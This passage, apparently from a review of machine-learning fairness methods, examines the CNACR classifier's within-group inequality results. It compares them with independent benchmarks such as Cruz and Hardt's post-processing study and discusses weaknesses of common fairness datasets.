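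Neither the middle nor the outer weight changed F1 on Adult significantly, so they do not explain the higher F1 there. The loss function does not explain it either, because with two classes CNACR's loss reduces to the SVM's hinge loss. The inner weight and the strength of regularisation remain possible causes. The method does not reliably raise F1, since CNACR's F1 was slightly below the SVM's in the 2025 drug-use experiment.

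### Inequality within groups

A method can equalise the averages of two groups and still treat people within each group more unequally. To check for this, Dentcheva and Tian use an index that Speicher and colleagues proposed in 2018. It gives each person a benefit $b$ of 1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a false negative and 2 for a false positive. The index is the variance of the benefits divided by twice the square of their mean $\mu$:

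$$I=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(b)}{2\mu^2}.$$

It splits exactly into a between-group part and a within-group part. CNACR lowered the within-group part relative to the SVM in every setting: by about 3% on Adult grouped by sex, 5.4–5.6% on Adult grouped by race, and 10–11% on ACSPublicCoverage. All the constraint methods raised it slightly. On ACSPublicCoverage grouped by sex, for example, the within-group part was 0.1453 for the SVM, 0.1294 for CNACR and 0.1456 for the covariance constraint.

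Dentcheva and Tian conclude that CNACR's gains in group fairness do not disadvantage individuals within a group. But a fall in the index is weak evidence of more equal treatment, because the index also tends to fall when a classifier predicts the positive class more often. False positives raise the mean benefit, and false negatives lower it. In the invented example, replacing the ordinary classifier with the balanced one lowers the index for the whole population from 0.190 to 0.141, although the number of mistakes rises from 300 to 320. The largest reductions also occurred on ACSPublicCoverage, where the outer weight produced the other gains.

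What counts as a benefit also depends on the application. In lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who will default, and it is questionable to count that as twice as good for the borrower as a correct decision.

### Independent benchmarks

Dentcheva and Tian designed CNACR and ran the tests themselves, so benchmarks by other researchers are a useful check on the usual size of such gains. In the largest relevant benchmark, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets, including ACSPublicCoverage with four racial groups. They combined five fairness methods, including Agarwal and colleagues' reductions, with gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They also took the most accurate model for each dataset and chose a separate decision threshold for each group, the post-processing approach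 of Hardt and colleagues. At every level of unfairness, measured by violations of equalised odds, the post-processed model matched or beat the accuracy of all the others.

Cruz and Hardt identify two errors in earlier comparisons of fairness methods. One is comparing methods that start from models of different quality, which can make a fairness method look better only because its underlying model is better. The other is comparing a method that leaves some of the gap between groups with one that must remove all of it. They address both errors by "unprocessing" a model trained for fairness, which means choosing the group thresholds that maximise its accuracy. They compare models in this unconstrained form, and can then apply the same fairness limit to each.

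The first error is a concern for CNACR because its class weights and regularisation may differ from the SVM's. The reliance on linear classifiers is also a concern. Cruz and Hardt's close-up plots of the most accurate and least unfair models include no methods based on logistic regression, and gradient boosting provided the best starting model on all five census datasets. A linear CNACR may therefore be fairer than a linear SVM but still worse than boosted trees with group thresholds.

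Unlike CNACR, post-processing requires the decision maker to know each person's group. Cruz and Hardt tested it only on tabular data. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) examines two standard post-processing methods, one of which sets group thresholds, and finds that neither is always robust and that which one does better depends on the dataset.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested a range of methods, including group DRO and a penalty on the gap between groups, on seven image datasets, including photographs of faces and skin lesions. Tan and colleagues first tuned ordinary training carefully and chose the model whose group accuracies came closest to the best seen for each group. They then looked for methods that narrowed the gap without lowering either group's accuracy. Most fairness methods did not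 clearly beat this baseline, but a combination of data augmentation techniques, which train on altered copies of the images, consistently did. The choice of optimiser and learning rate also affected fairness, so almost any method can look good when compared with a poorly tuned baseline.

Tan and colleagues require that no group do worse than under ordinary training. The penalty also protects against levelling down, but less strictly, because it allows one group to do worse if another gains enough.

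The choice of data also limits the evidence. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that most methods for balancing individual and group fairness are tested on three datasets: Adult, COMPAS (criminal reoffending) and German Credit. *BiMi Sheets* cites work by Fabris and colleagues, who judge all three unsuitable for comparing fairness methods. Cruz and Hardt avoided German Credit because it has only 1,000 records, dating from 1973–1975, and a person's sex cannot be recovered accurately from it. They avoided COMPAS because of measurement bias and because its features leak information about the outcome.

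CNACR's clearest success is the effect of the middle weight on Adult. ACSPublicCoverage is larger and more recent, but its groups have such similar coverage rates that the middle penalty had little unfairness to correct. A better test would use a recent dataset on which ordinary training produces a large gap. ACSIncome, a modern version of Adult with 1.6 million records, is a good candidate because Cruz and Hardt's most accurate model on it had a gap of 0.38 between racial groups in true or false positive rates.
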